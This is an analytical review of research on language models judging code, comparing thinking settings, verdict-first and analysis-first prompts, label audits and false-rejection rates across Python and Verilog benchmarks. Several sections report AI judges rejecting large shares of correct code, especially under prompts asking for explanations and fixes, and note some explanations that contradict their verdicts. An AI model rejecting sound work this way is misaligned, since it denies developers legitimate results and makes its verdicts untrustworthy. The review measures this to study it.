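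In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models to accept or reject 114 correct and 114 buggy modules, one at a time, in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. With thinking off, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected two correct modules and accepted four buggy ones. With thinking on, it rejected two correct modules and accepted three buggy ones. Because the model made only six mistakes without thinking, there was little room for thinking to improve its score, and harder modules might have produced a difference.

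Mahmud's other results suggest that weaker judges would have had more to gain. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the judge to trace the circuit step by step, three models that normally gave short answers improved by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Models that already reasoned at length changed little. Thinking and asking for the reason first may therefore provide much the same benefit.

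### Valid and invalid simulation code

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking affects the judging of programs that simulate heat, waves and fluid flow. They took 32 valid Python programs and made an invalid version of each by introducing small defects, such as a flipped sign or an extra term. The invalid versions still run, but their physics is wrong. Each program appeared in four forms: with its original comments, without comments, with comments from an unrelated program, and with meaningless variable names. This made 128 valid and 128 invalid programs.

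The judge first read the program and gave a yes-or-no verdict and a validity score from 0 to 10, followed by explanations. It could then take up to six actions to run or modify the program and examine the results, and could revise its answer afterward. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either thinking off or a budget of 8,192 thinking tokens, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at either a low or high thinking level.

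| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | Gemini 3.7 Flash, low | Gemini 3.7 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid programs rejected after running code | 121 of 128 | 120 of 128 | 123 of 128 | 124 of 128 |
| Invalid version scored above valid one, reading only | 12% | 15% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Same, after running code | 13% | 6% | near 0% | near 0% |

Thinking made almost no difference to how often the models rejected invalid programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about 94% of them with or without thinking, and Gemini 3.7 Flash rejected 96% at the low thinking level and 97% at the high level.

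The weakest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, accepted only 25% of valid programs when the comments came from an unrelated program, even after running code. Its high rejection rate on invalid programs was therefore partly due to strictness. Gemini 3.7 Flash at the high level had an overall accuracy of about 95% after running code, which implies that it accepted roughly 93% of valid programs across all four forms.

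The validity scores show whether thinking helped the judge tell valid programs from invalid ones, because strictness affects both versions of a program alike. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could only read the code, thinking did not help. It ranked the invalid version above the valid one slightly more often with thinking (15%) than without (12%). When it could also run the code, the rate with thinking fell to 6%, while the rate without thinking stayed about the same. The model therefore seems to have needed thinking to make good use of what it observed.

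Berman and colleagues note that the judges were much better at finding defects than at deciding whether a defect made a program invalid. The programs in the study are textbook illustrations rather than high-precision simulations, so a judge can correctly point out a flaw that doesn't matter and then reject a valid program for it. More thinking could lead judges to find more such flaws, though the experiment does not measure this.

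### Reasoning that continues with thinking off

A model with thinking switched off may still reason in its visible response. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in six models, using general questions rather than code reviews. Another model, GPT-5.5, read the text before each answer and decided whether it contained a step of reasoning. Five human annotators agreed with its decisions 98.8% of the time on average.

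| Type of question | Reasoning with thinking off | Reasoning when also told to give only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The low figure for yes-or-no questions may not apply to code judges. Most of those questions were about facts or a short passage, while a judge has to check someone else's solution. Lei and colleagues tested something closer to that task by asking Qwen3-32B whether proposed answers to maths questions were correct. With thinking off, the model still wrote out its reasoning in 36.9% of its replies.

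A judge model may still write out some reasoning when its thinking mode is off. If that reasoning helps the judge, comparing scores with thinking on and off will understate how much thinking improves on a verdict given without any reasoning. Pairwise tests are especially likely to have this problem because choosing between two programs is a multiple-choice question. The Qwen3 results on RewardBench could be affected, and the true advantage over a verdict without reasoning might be larger than 19 points.

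The problem is smaller in the experiments by Mahmud and by Berman and colleagues, because their formats require the verdict before any explanation. But thinking can't be turned off completely in some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash ran only at low and high thinking levels, so its results show the effect of more thinking but don't compare thinking with no thinking.

Telling the model to give only the answer almost eliminated visible reasoning on yes-or-no questions, and accuracy stayed near 85%. A stronger method is to begin the model's reply with "The answer is" and let it continue. When Lei and colleagues did this with four models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7%. Some replies were also malformed, so a researcher who used this method on a code judge could mistake a formatting problem for the effect of not reasoning.

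### From choosing between two programs to judging one

Pairwise scores don't measure how strict a judge is, so a judge that has become better at choosing between two programs can still be poor at grading a single program.

Signal detection theory gives a rough conversion. If the judge picks the less suspicious program of the two, and seeing them together provides no extra information, then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d' / √2)

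where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A pairwise accuracy of 80%, about the average for Claude 4 Sonnet in CodeJudgeBench, corresponds to a d' of 1.19. The same discrimination allows very different single-program judges:

| Threshold | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 46% | 10% |
| Balanced | 72% | 28% |
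| Strict | 90% | 54% |

The strict judge would reject more than half of all correct code, and its pairwise score would not show this. Thinking does not guarantee a good threshold for accepting code either, since the judges that rejected more correct code under Farrag's explain-and-fix prompt ran at default or high reasoning settings.

The conversion may also be too generous, because a judge that sees two programs together knows that exactly one is correct and can focus on where they differ. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having ten thinking models score each code-generation response alone, from one to five. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs and the buggy one in 7.6%, with ties in the other 46.9%. If a coin toss settled the ties, it would be right 68.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% when it saw both programs. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same calculation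 gives 44.8%, down from 67.1%, so it lost all of its advantage over guessing. The ties don't show how strict these judges were, since two programs can tie with the highest score or the lowest.

Mahmud found a similar difference with circuits. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both modules of a pair correctly in 93.9% of cases when given them separately, and picked the correct module in both presentation orders in 98% of cases when given them side by side. An ordinary review has no correct second version to compare with.

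## What did the studies find that reported worse grading when judges had to explain?

Judges rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and fix any code they rejected. For GPT-4o, the false-rejection rate on one benchmark nearly tripled. The result comes from two papers by Jin and Chen. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (August 2025) tested three models on correct programs only. A longer study, published in March 2026, tested five models and added buggy programs, so it also measures how often judges accept incorrect code.

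In the longer study, asking for an explanation alone made some judges stricter and others more lenient. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised false rejections for every model, but by very different amounts.

### Paired programs and three prompts

The 2026 study uses short Python tasks from three benchmarks. It pairs a correct program with a buggy one for the same written requirement. In the released data, Farrag counted 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and 40 from QuixBugs. HumanEval's pairs came from an existing dataset in which someone had inserted a fault into each correct solution, and QuixBugs already paired its defective programs with corrections. Jin and Chen built MBPP's buggy programs themselves, mostly by joining the faulty opening of a program to the rest of the correct solution.

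The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3.1. All ran at temperature zero, to keep their output as repeatable as possible. Jin and Chen gave them the verdict-only prompt, Direct, and the two verdict-first prompts, Direct+Explain and Full. Direct+Explain asks for a brief explanation whichever the answer is. Full casts the model as a senior software engineer who specializes in code review, shows it the requirement and the program, and sets three steps:

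1. Ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and answer only YES or NO: does the code satisfy the requirement?
2. If the answer was NO, explain why, referring to particular lines, conditions or behaviors.
3. If the answer was NO, fix the code.

Under Full, then, a judge that answers YES has finished, while a judge that answers NO still has most of its work to do.

These prompts put the verdict first, but Jin and Chen do not always describe them that way. In one passage they say the model "is initially asked to explain any discrepancies" between code and requirement. They also cite Tong and Zhang's CodeJudge to support their design, although CodeJudge analyzes the program before deciding. Later they call the richer prompts chain-of-thought style. A reader who relied on these passages would conclude that step-by-step reasoning had made the judges worse, but the template contains no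 instruction to reason step by step.

The scoring followed the template. According to Farrag, the original script takes the first YES or NO anywhere in the response, so if a judge reversed its answer while explaining, the script still recorded the first one.

### Error rates for the five judges

The table gives the rates on HumanEval under Direct, Direct+Explain and Full, in that order.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
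|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2% | 2.4 / 0 / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0% | 2.4 / 1.2 / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1% | 8.5 / 7.3 / 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1% | 17.1 / 6.7 / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8% | 6.7 / 14.6 / 4.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude started with identical error rates, but under Full, GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs rose by 47 percentage points and Claude's by about 10. GPT-4o accepted 121 of the 164 correct programs before the change and only 44 under Full, so it must have reversed at least 77 correct verdicts.

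False rejections on the other two benchmarks, again under Direct, Direct+Explain and Full, were as follows.

| Judge | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9% | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3% | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6% | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2% | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3% | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5% |

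Full produced more false rejections than Direct in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The increase ranged from 3.8 points for Claude on MBPP to 52.0 points for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Farrag averaged the 15 results and found that false rejections rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, while false acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

Direct+Explain had much less consistent effects, raising false rejections in eight combinations, lowering them in six and leaving one unchanged. The false rejection rate rose by about 9 points on average, but only because it rose by about 27 points each for GPT-4o and Llama. For the other three models, it fell by an average of nearly 3 points. Mistral in particular became more lenient. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 51 correct programs instead of 59, and wrongly accepted 24 buggy ones instead of 11.

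Having to explain therefore did not consistently make judges reject more correct code. Also asking for a fix had a more consistent effect. False rejections rose from Direct+Explain to Full on every benchmark for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting about nine in ten correct programs. But Full also differs from Direct+Explain in other ways, such as using numbered steps and asking for an explanation only after a NO, so the request for a fix may not account for the whole difference.

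### What GPT-4o's extra rejections bought

GPT-4o's results on HumanEval show how one-sided the trade can be:

| | Direct | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 43 of 164 | 120 of 164 |
| Buggy programs accepted | 4 of 164 | 0 of 164 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 63.4% |

The richer prompt, Full, led to 77 more false rejections and 4 fewer false acceptances, or about 19 wrongly rejected programs for each extra bug caught. Direct+Explain had already eliminated the false acceptances while adding 53 false rejections. Full added the other 24 with no measurable improvement.

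Half of the programs in this experiment are buggy. In a setting with a different share b of buggy programs, and assuming the judge's error rates stay the same,

extra false rejections per extra bug caught = ((1 − b) / b) × (rise in false-rejection rate / fall in false-acceptance rate)

The second factor is 77/4 for GPT-4o, so the price depends heavily on b.

| Share of programs that are buggy | Accuracy, Direct | Accuracy, Full | Extra false rejections per extra bug caught |
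|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2% | 34.1% | 173 |
| 50% | 85.7% | 63.4% | 19 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 2 |

If a team submitted 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy, GPT-4o would wrongly reject 236 of the 900 correct programs under Direct and miss two or three of the buggy ones. It would wrongly reject 659 correct programs under Full and miss no buggy ones. Only 13% of the programs it rejected under Full would be buggy, compared with 29% under Direct, so developers would have good reason to ignore its rejections.

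Jin and Chen argue that the best prompt depends on how harmful each type of error is, and that a team that cannot tolerate accepting buggy code might choose a strict one. By the formula, if 10% of the programs are buggy, Full is the better choice for GPT-4o only when a missed bug is at least 173 times as harmful as a false rejection. That could be true for software in a medical device, though a team developing it would presumably run tests as well. If the two errors are equally harmful, Full is the better choice only when more than 95% of the programs are buggy.

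Claude had a better trade-off. When it had to explain, it made 16 more false rejections and 3 fewer false acceptances. That is about 5 more false rejections for each extra bug caught in the even mix, and 48 with 10% buggy programs. Its accuracy on HumanEval fell from 85.7% to 81.7%.

These ratios are based on very few missed bugs. A judge that accepts none of 164 buggy programs could still have an underlying false-acceptance rate of nearly 2%, in which case GPT-4o's gain from the richer prompt would be close to zero. The rise in false rejections is far too large to be due to chance.

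### Stricter, or worse at telling programs apart?

GPT-4o might have kept the same ability to recognize bugs and only moved its threshold, which d' can help to settle. Because GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs under the two richer prompts, its d' needs a correction there. The standard one adds half an error to each count and one to each total. Applied to all the HumanEval results, it gives these values of d':

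| Judge | Direct | Direct+Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Claude became stricter but no worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Its d' rose slightly, to 2.7 with the correction or 2.9 without it, though the rise depends on three buggy programs. Gemini's d' was the same under Full as under Direct.

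GPT-4o probably did lose some discrimination under Full, but the evidence is weak because its false acceptances were already at zero. If its d' had stayed at 2.6 while it rejected 73.2% of correct programs, it would have accepted about one buggy program in 1,600. The experiment had 164 buggy programs, too few to distinguish that from a somewhat worse judge. On QuixBugs, where false acceptances could still fall, GPT-4o accepted 5% of buggy programs under both Direct+Explain and Full, while its false rejections rose from 45% to 60%. Its grading there got worse, because one kind of error increased and the other didn't decrease, but the difference is six verdicts on 40 programs.

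Averaged over the five judges, d' falls only from 1.9 to 1.8. No change in the table exceeds two standard errors if the results under different prompts are treated as independent samples. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from a change in strictness.

### Figures that don't agree

The two papers give different error rates for what appears to be the same test. Jin and Chen reported in 2025 that GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs under Direct, 22.0% under Direct+Explain and 11.0% under Full, so it wrongly rejected 47.6%, 78.0% and 89.0%. The later paper gives much lower false-rejection rates of 26.2%, 58.5% and 73.2%. The increase from Direct to Full is similar, at 41 points in the earlier paper and 47 in the later one, so the effect looks more stable than the error rate under Direct.

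The pattern is different on MBPP, where the two papers nearly agree on GPT-4o's false rejection rate under Direct (36.3% and 35.9%) but not under Full (69.1% in the earlier paper and 87.9% in the later one). Gemini's Direct results also match closely on MBPP and QuixBugs but differ by 15 points on HumanEval. Jin and Chen do not explain the differences, though they may have changed how they presented the HumanEval tasks.

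The earlier paper also overstates how general the effect was. It reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20 to 40 points under Full, but only GPT-4o lost that much. Gemini lost at most 6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 11. Claude accepted 66.1% of correct MBPP programs with Direct+Explain, compared with 56.9% with Direct.

There is a second discrepancy inside the 2026 paper. Jin and Chen report the Full results twice, once in the comparison of prompts and once as the starting point for a filter that runs the judge's proposed fix. The model names and benchmarks are the same (apart from Mistral, whose version number changes), but the rates are not. These are the false rejections on HumanEval:

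| Judge | Direct | Full, comparison of prompts | Full, before the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The choice between the two sets of figures makes little difference for GPT-4o, but it determines whether Gemini shows any effect at all. In the second set, Gemini rejected slightly fewer correct programs under Full than under Direct on HumanEval, and about 5 points fewer on both MBPP and QuixBugs. Claude's false rejections, by contrast, rise by 20 points instead of 10, and its false acceptances are 1.9% instead of 0.6%, which would put its d' at about 2.2, down from 2.6. The conclusion that Claude only became stricter therefore depends on which set is right.

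Results on QuixBugs are even less stable, because each program counts for 2.5 percentage points. In the comparison of prompts, Llama with the Full prompt did worse than chance, rejecting 77.5% of correct programs and only 70% of buggy ones. In the other set, it rejected 70% of correct programs and 82.5% of buggy ones.

Jin and Chen note that hosted models can vary slightly even at temperature zero. Differences of 10 points on 164 programs seem too large for that, so the model version or the scoring may also have changed. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few points between prompts in this study is not good evidence of an effect. The large rises for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral appear in both sets of figures.

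### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

Each judge sees the same programs under every prompt and gives its verdict before writing any explanation or fix, so a consistent shift in the verdicts must come from the request for an explanation or a fix, not from the explanation itself. The request made a large difference for some judges, especially GPT-4o. Some explanations contradicted the verdict they followed, which is easier to understand if the explanation had no part in producing the verdict.

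Which aspect of the request mattered is less clear. Jin and Chen used a single wording for each prompt and acknowledge that small changes in phrasing could alter the results. They also note that a richer prompt may imply different standards, for instance by inviting criticism of style or efficiency, which the requirement never mentions. A judge given the Full prompt might then apply a stricter standard even though its reasoning ability is unchanged.

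These results don't test reasoning before a verdict. Testing that would require running a rationale-first prompt on the same pairs and comparing it with Direct. The worse verdicts came from a verdict-first prompt, so they don't contradict earlier research that found intermediate steps improve a model's answers, since those steps came before the answer. Jin and Chen present their result as surprising because of that research.

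Jin and Chen's 2025 paper includes a test of this kind, which they offered as a remedy. They wrote two prompts that drop the request for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. In the Two-Phase Reflective prompt, the judge lists what the code must do, marks each requirement as met or not, and decides on that basis. In the Behavioral Comparison prompt, it summarizes what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point before deciding. The table gives the share of correct programs accepted on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, in that order.

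| Judge | Direct | Two-Phase Reflective | Behavioral Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 / 63.7 / 62.5% | 72.0 / 48.3 / 70.0% | 85.4 / 68.9 / 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 / 66.5 / 72.5% | 67.7 / 69.1 / 82.5% | 73.8 / 62.5 / 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 / 56.9 / 80.0% | 82.9 / 66.1 / 77.5% | 78.0 / 62.7 / 82.5% |

Acceptance rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons with Direct, fell in three and stayed the same in one. GPT-4o, whose grading worsened most when it explained afterwards, improved most when it analyzed beforehand. On HumanEval, it accepted 11.0% of correct programs under Full and 85.4% under Behavioral Comparison. But its acceptance on MBPP fell by 15 points under the Two-Phase prompt, perhaps because a list of obligations gives a judge more grounds for rejection.

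These results suggest that the order of analysis and verdict matters a great deal, but they can't show that analyzing first made the judges more accurate, because the 2025 experiment had no buggy programs. A judge that answered YES to everything would have scored 100%. The analysis-first prompts may have helped the judges recognize correct code, or only made them more lenient. Jin and Chen could have tested this a few months later, when they assembled the buggy programs, but the 2026 paper tests only the three verdict-first prompts.

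## Does the effect hold with newer models and checked labels?

The effect holds but is much smaller. In November 2026, Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models, and all six rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. False rejections rose by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with 18.8 in the original study. The rise shrank to 2.2 points after Farrag removed programs that the benchmarks had wrongly labelled correct.

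### Six newer judges and a margin fixed in advance

Farrag reused the programs, prompts and scoring code from the original study's public files and had no contact with its authors. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each from a different company. Every model judged every program once under each of the three prompts (Direct, Direct+Explain and Full). Farrag also added Java, using translations of the 164 HumanEval tasks.

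Before the main run, Farrag chose five points as the smallest rise in false rejections that would justify switching prompts. The study needed a minimum because a large experiment can detect a rise too small to matter, and setting it in advance meant it couldn't be chosen to suit the result. The planned analysis detected a true five-point difference in all 200 simulated runs.

Farrag changed two details of the set-up, leaving the temperature at each provider's default instead of zero and writing a stricter script for reading verdicts. The old and new scripts disagreed on only 28 of 30,597 answers, so the new script hardly affects the results.

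### Tests that never ran

When a label is wrong, a judge that gets the program right appears to have made an error. Farrag therefore checked the labels and found the worst problems in MBPP. In outline, the released test for one of its tasks looks like this:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(5) == 4
    # two more assertions

# the script ends without calling check
```

The released verification step defines `check` but never calls it, so any program that loads without an error passes. All 533 of the supposedly correct MBPP programs passed, along with 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag added the missing call, 507 of the supposedly correct programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

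The assertion in this example is also wrong. The task asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5, the answer is 5, because 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The program labeled correct returns 4. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6! is not divisible by 7. If a judge correctly rejects this program, the benchmark counts that as a false rejection.

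MBPP also draws its 533 pairs from only 91 tasks, so each program labeled correct appears in about six pairs on average, and one wrong label can count against a judge several times. Eight of the 91 programs labeled correct failed stronger tests, and those eight appear in 46 pairs.

Of 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 don't compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompt tells judges to ignore. In 28 cases, restoring the indentation produced a program that passed its tests and had no known defect. If a judge followed the instruction and accepted one of these, its verdict would be counted as a false acceptance.

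Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests for its task and removed duplicates, programs that did not compile, and programs whose results contradicted their labels. This left 1,036 programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The audit could not catch every error, since for 60 of the 91 MBPP tasks the strongest usable test was still the three original assertions, and the factorial program passed the audit.

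### A smaller rise in all six models

The table gives the share of programs labelled correct in the audit that each judge rejected. The last column compares verdicts by the same judge on the same program.

| Judge | Direct | Direct+Explain | Full | Rise, Direct to Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 8.3 |
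| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 7.8 |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 5.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rise runs from 4.0 to 6.7 points, so the effect is clearly real, but we can't tell whether it reaches the five-point margin. False acceptances barely changed, from 1.0% under Direct to 0.8% under Full. Farrag collected only one answer per program and prompt, which adds some noise to each judge's figure, but chance is unlikely to have moved all six in the same direction.

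Asking for an explanation caused most of the rise, adding 3.4 points, and asking for a fix as well added another 1.9. The request for an explanation raised false rejections for every judge here, whereas in the original study it had made some models stricter and others more lenient. The request for a fix mattered less than the older results suggested, and it did not make GPT-6 Luna any stricter.

The rise was smaller in stronger models. After fixing the main design, Farrag added a stronger model from two of the six companies:

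| Model | False rejections under Full | Rise, Direct to Full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.6% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.4% | 2.1 |

The interval for Qwen 3.7 Plus includes zero. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that asking for explanations does less harm when the judge is strong. Even so, the false-rejection rate of Claude Opus 5.5 roughly doubled from about 1.9%.

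### Rejections that turned out to be right

A program can pass its tests and still fail on an input they don't include. After the main run, Farrag examined all 135 audited "correct" programs that at least one judge had rejected under Full, and tested them with counterexamples taken from the requirements and the judges' objections. Together with other checks, this exposed defects in 79 of the 424 programs. Many of the defective programs were Java translations with faults that the Python originals don't have, such as integer overflow. Of the 39 defects newly confirmed by this examination, 29 had already appeared in the objections of a judge that rejected the program.

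With these adjudicated labels, false rejections fell to 3.7% under Direct and 5.9% under Full. The rate was 2.2 points higher under Full (interval 1.1 to 3.2), below the five-point margin. This difference depends partly on 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer grows too large for its type. If they count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%, a difference of 3.7 points.

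The adjudication also showed that many of the extra rejections under Full, the richer prompt, were of defective programs that the benchmark had labeled correct. Under the audited labels, Full led to a net 136 more rejections of "correct" programs than Direct. By a rough calculation from Farrag's rates, only about 45 of these were of programs that still counted as correct after adjudication. The other 90 or so were of defective programs, though in about 40 cases the defect appeared only at a numeric limit. Judges rejected roughly 40% of programs with such hidden defects under Direct and 60% under Full.

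These figures may make the judges look more accurate than they are. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that some judge had rejected, so a defective program that every judge accepted would usually remain in the correct group. Such a program would make the false-rejection rates slightly too low and would not count as a missed bug. Farrag also made these checks after seeing the results. For both reasons, the main estimate still uses the audited labels, and the adjudicated labels serve as a sensitivity check.

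### Comparison with the original study

With the original labels, the newer judges made fewer errors of both kinds. The table shows average error rates under Direct and Full, and the d' (discrimination) and criterion (higher means stricter) calculated from them.

| | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original scoring | 41.9 → 60.7% | 11.5 → 7.9% | 1.4 → 1.1 | 0.50 → 0.84 |
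| Farrag, original scoring | 14.9 → 20.3% | 6.8 → 5.6% | 2.5 → 2.4 | 0.23 → 0.38 |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6 → 16.0% | 1.0 → 0.8% | 3.6 → 3.4 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Farrag, adjudicated labels | 3.7 → 5.9% | 1.0 → 0.8% | 4.1 → 4.0 | 0.27 → 0.42 |

Averages over different judges give only approximate values of d', but the differences between the rows are large. With the same programs and scoring, d' under Direct was 2.5 for the newer models and 1.4 for the older ones. Better models are the most likely reason, though the sampling settings, system prompt and access method also changed. Bad labels can also lower a good judge's measured d'. Cleaning the labels raised d' from 2.5 to 3.6 with the same models, though the audited figures also include Java and weight the programs differently.

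Farrag points out that the relative increase was similar in the two studies. Full produced 1.45 times as many false rejections as Direct in the original, and between 1.37 and 1.51 times as many in the replication, depending on the scoring. But with the same scoring, the criterion rose by 0.34 in the original and only 0.15 in the replication, which suggests that the newer models start from a lower rate and are also less affected by the prompt. When a judge rejects few correct programs, a small change in its threshold can increase false rejections by a large proportion, so equal ratios don't imply equal changes in strictness.

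Most of the prompt's effect on the newer judges looks like added strictness. If their discrimination had stayed the same while false rejections rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, false acceptances would have fallen from 1.0% to about 0.5%. They fell to 0.8%, a difference of about 11 verdicts out of nearly 3,700. The confidence interval for the change in false acceptances runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.1, which includes the predicted fall of 0.5. The small drop in d' could therefore be chance, but this experiment can't rule out a slight loss of discrimination because the judges caught almost every planted bug under either prompt.

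### What developers get in return

Under Full, a developer also gets an explanation and a proposed repair for each rejected program, and Farrag checked whether these were any good.

A second model compared each explanation with the difference between the buggy and correct programs. It judged that the explanation identified the planted defect in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections. In a separate test, the checking models distinguished 30 genuine explanations from 30 that Farrag had rewritten to attribute the defect to a correct line. No human checked the explanations from the main experiment.

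The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of correct rejections. The pass rate depends on how strict the tests are. On MBPP, 98.0% of fixes passed where the tests were the three original assertions, but 68.0% passed where the larger MBPP+ suite was available. Across the two strongest suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the rate was 85.1%.

Fixes to correct programs carry a different risk, because a developer who applies one without testing it could break working code. Of the fixes proposed after a false rejection under the audited labels, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. Among programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, the share was 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes).

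Farrag combined these rates to project what a team would see per 100 submissions, using the adjudicated labels:

| | Direct, 10 buggy | Full, 10 buggy | Direct, 30 buggy | Full, 30 buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Defects located | – | 9.9 | – | 29.6 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | – | 9.2 | – | 27.7 |

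With 10 buggy programs, the team would get about two more false alarms and nine working repairs. With the audited labels, the number of extra false alarms rises to 4.9. The trade-off looks good if a developer reads the explanations and tests the repairs. An automated system that uses only the verdict would get more false alarms and almost no benefit, since both prompts catch nearly all the planted bugs.

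The projection applies to short, self-contained functions with written requirements. Reviews of real projects involve larger changes and other code that the judge may not see. Farrag also did not time any developers, so we don't know how much work the explanations save.

### The judges could already reason under Direct

Farrag ran five of the judges with their default reasoning settings and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort, so the Direct condition in this experiment did not rule out reasoning.

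DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, says that V4 thinks by default, at high effort. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the newer model on one's own machines, also has thinking on by default. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that at high effort Claude thinks on most requests that would benefit, though no setting guarantees it. Anthropic also notes that the effort setting works with thinking on or off, so the setting alone doesn't show how often Haiku reasoned before its verdict.

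The comparison between Direct and Full therefore mostly tests the effect of asking for an explanation, since judges could reason first under both prompts. It shows that this request can make a judge stricter even when the judge can think beforehand, but it doesn't show what the thinking contributed. The request may also have changed the hidden reasoning, since a model told to explain and repair a fault might look harder for one before it answers. Measuring the effect of the reasoning would require running the same judges on the same programs with thinking turned off.

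### How strict current models are with Verilog

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench, also from November 2026, provides a separate check on how often newer models reject correct code. Twelve models judged its Verilog modules under the standard verdict-first prompt. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. These are the error rates for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
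|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The twelve models together made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so the judges differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. Older models such as GPT-4.1 had the highest false rejection rates, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the correct modules.

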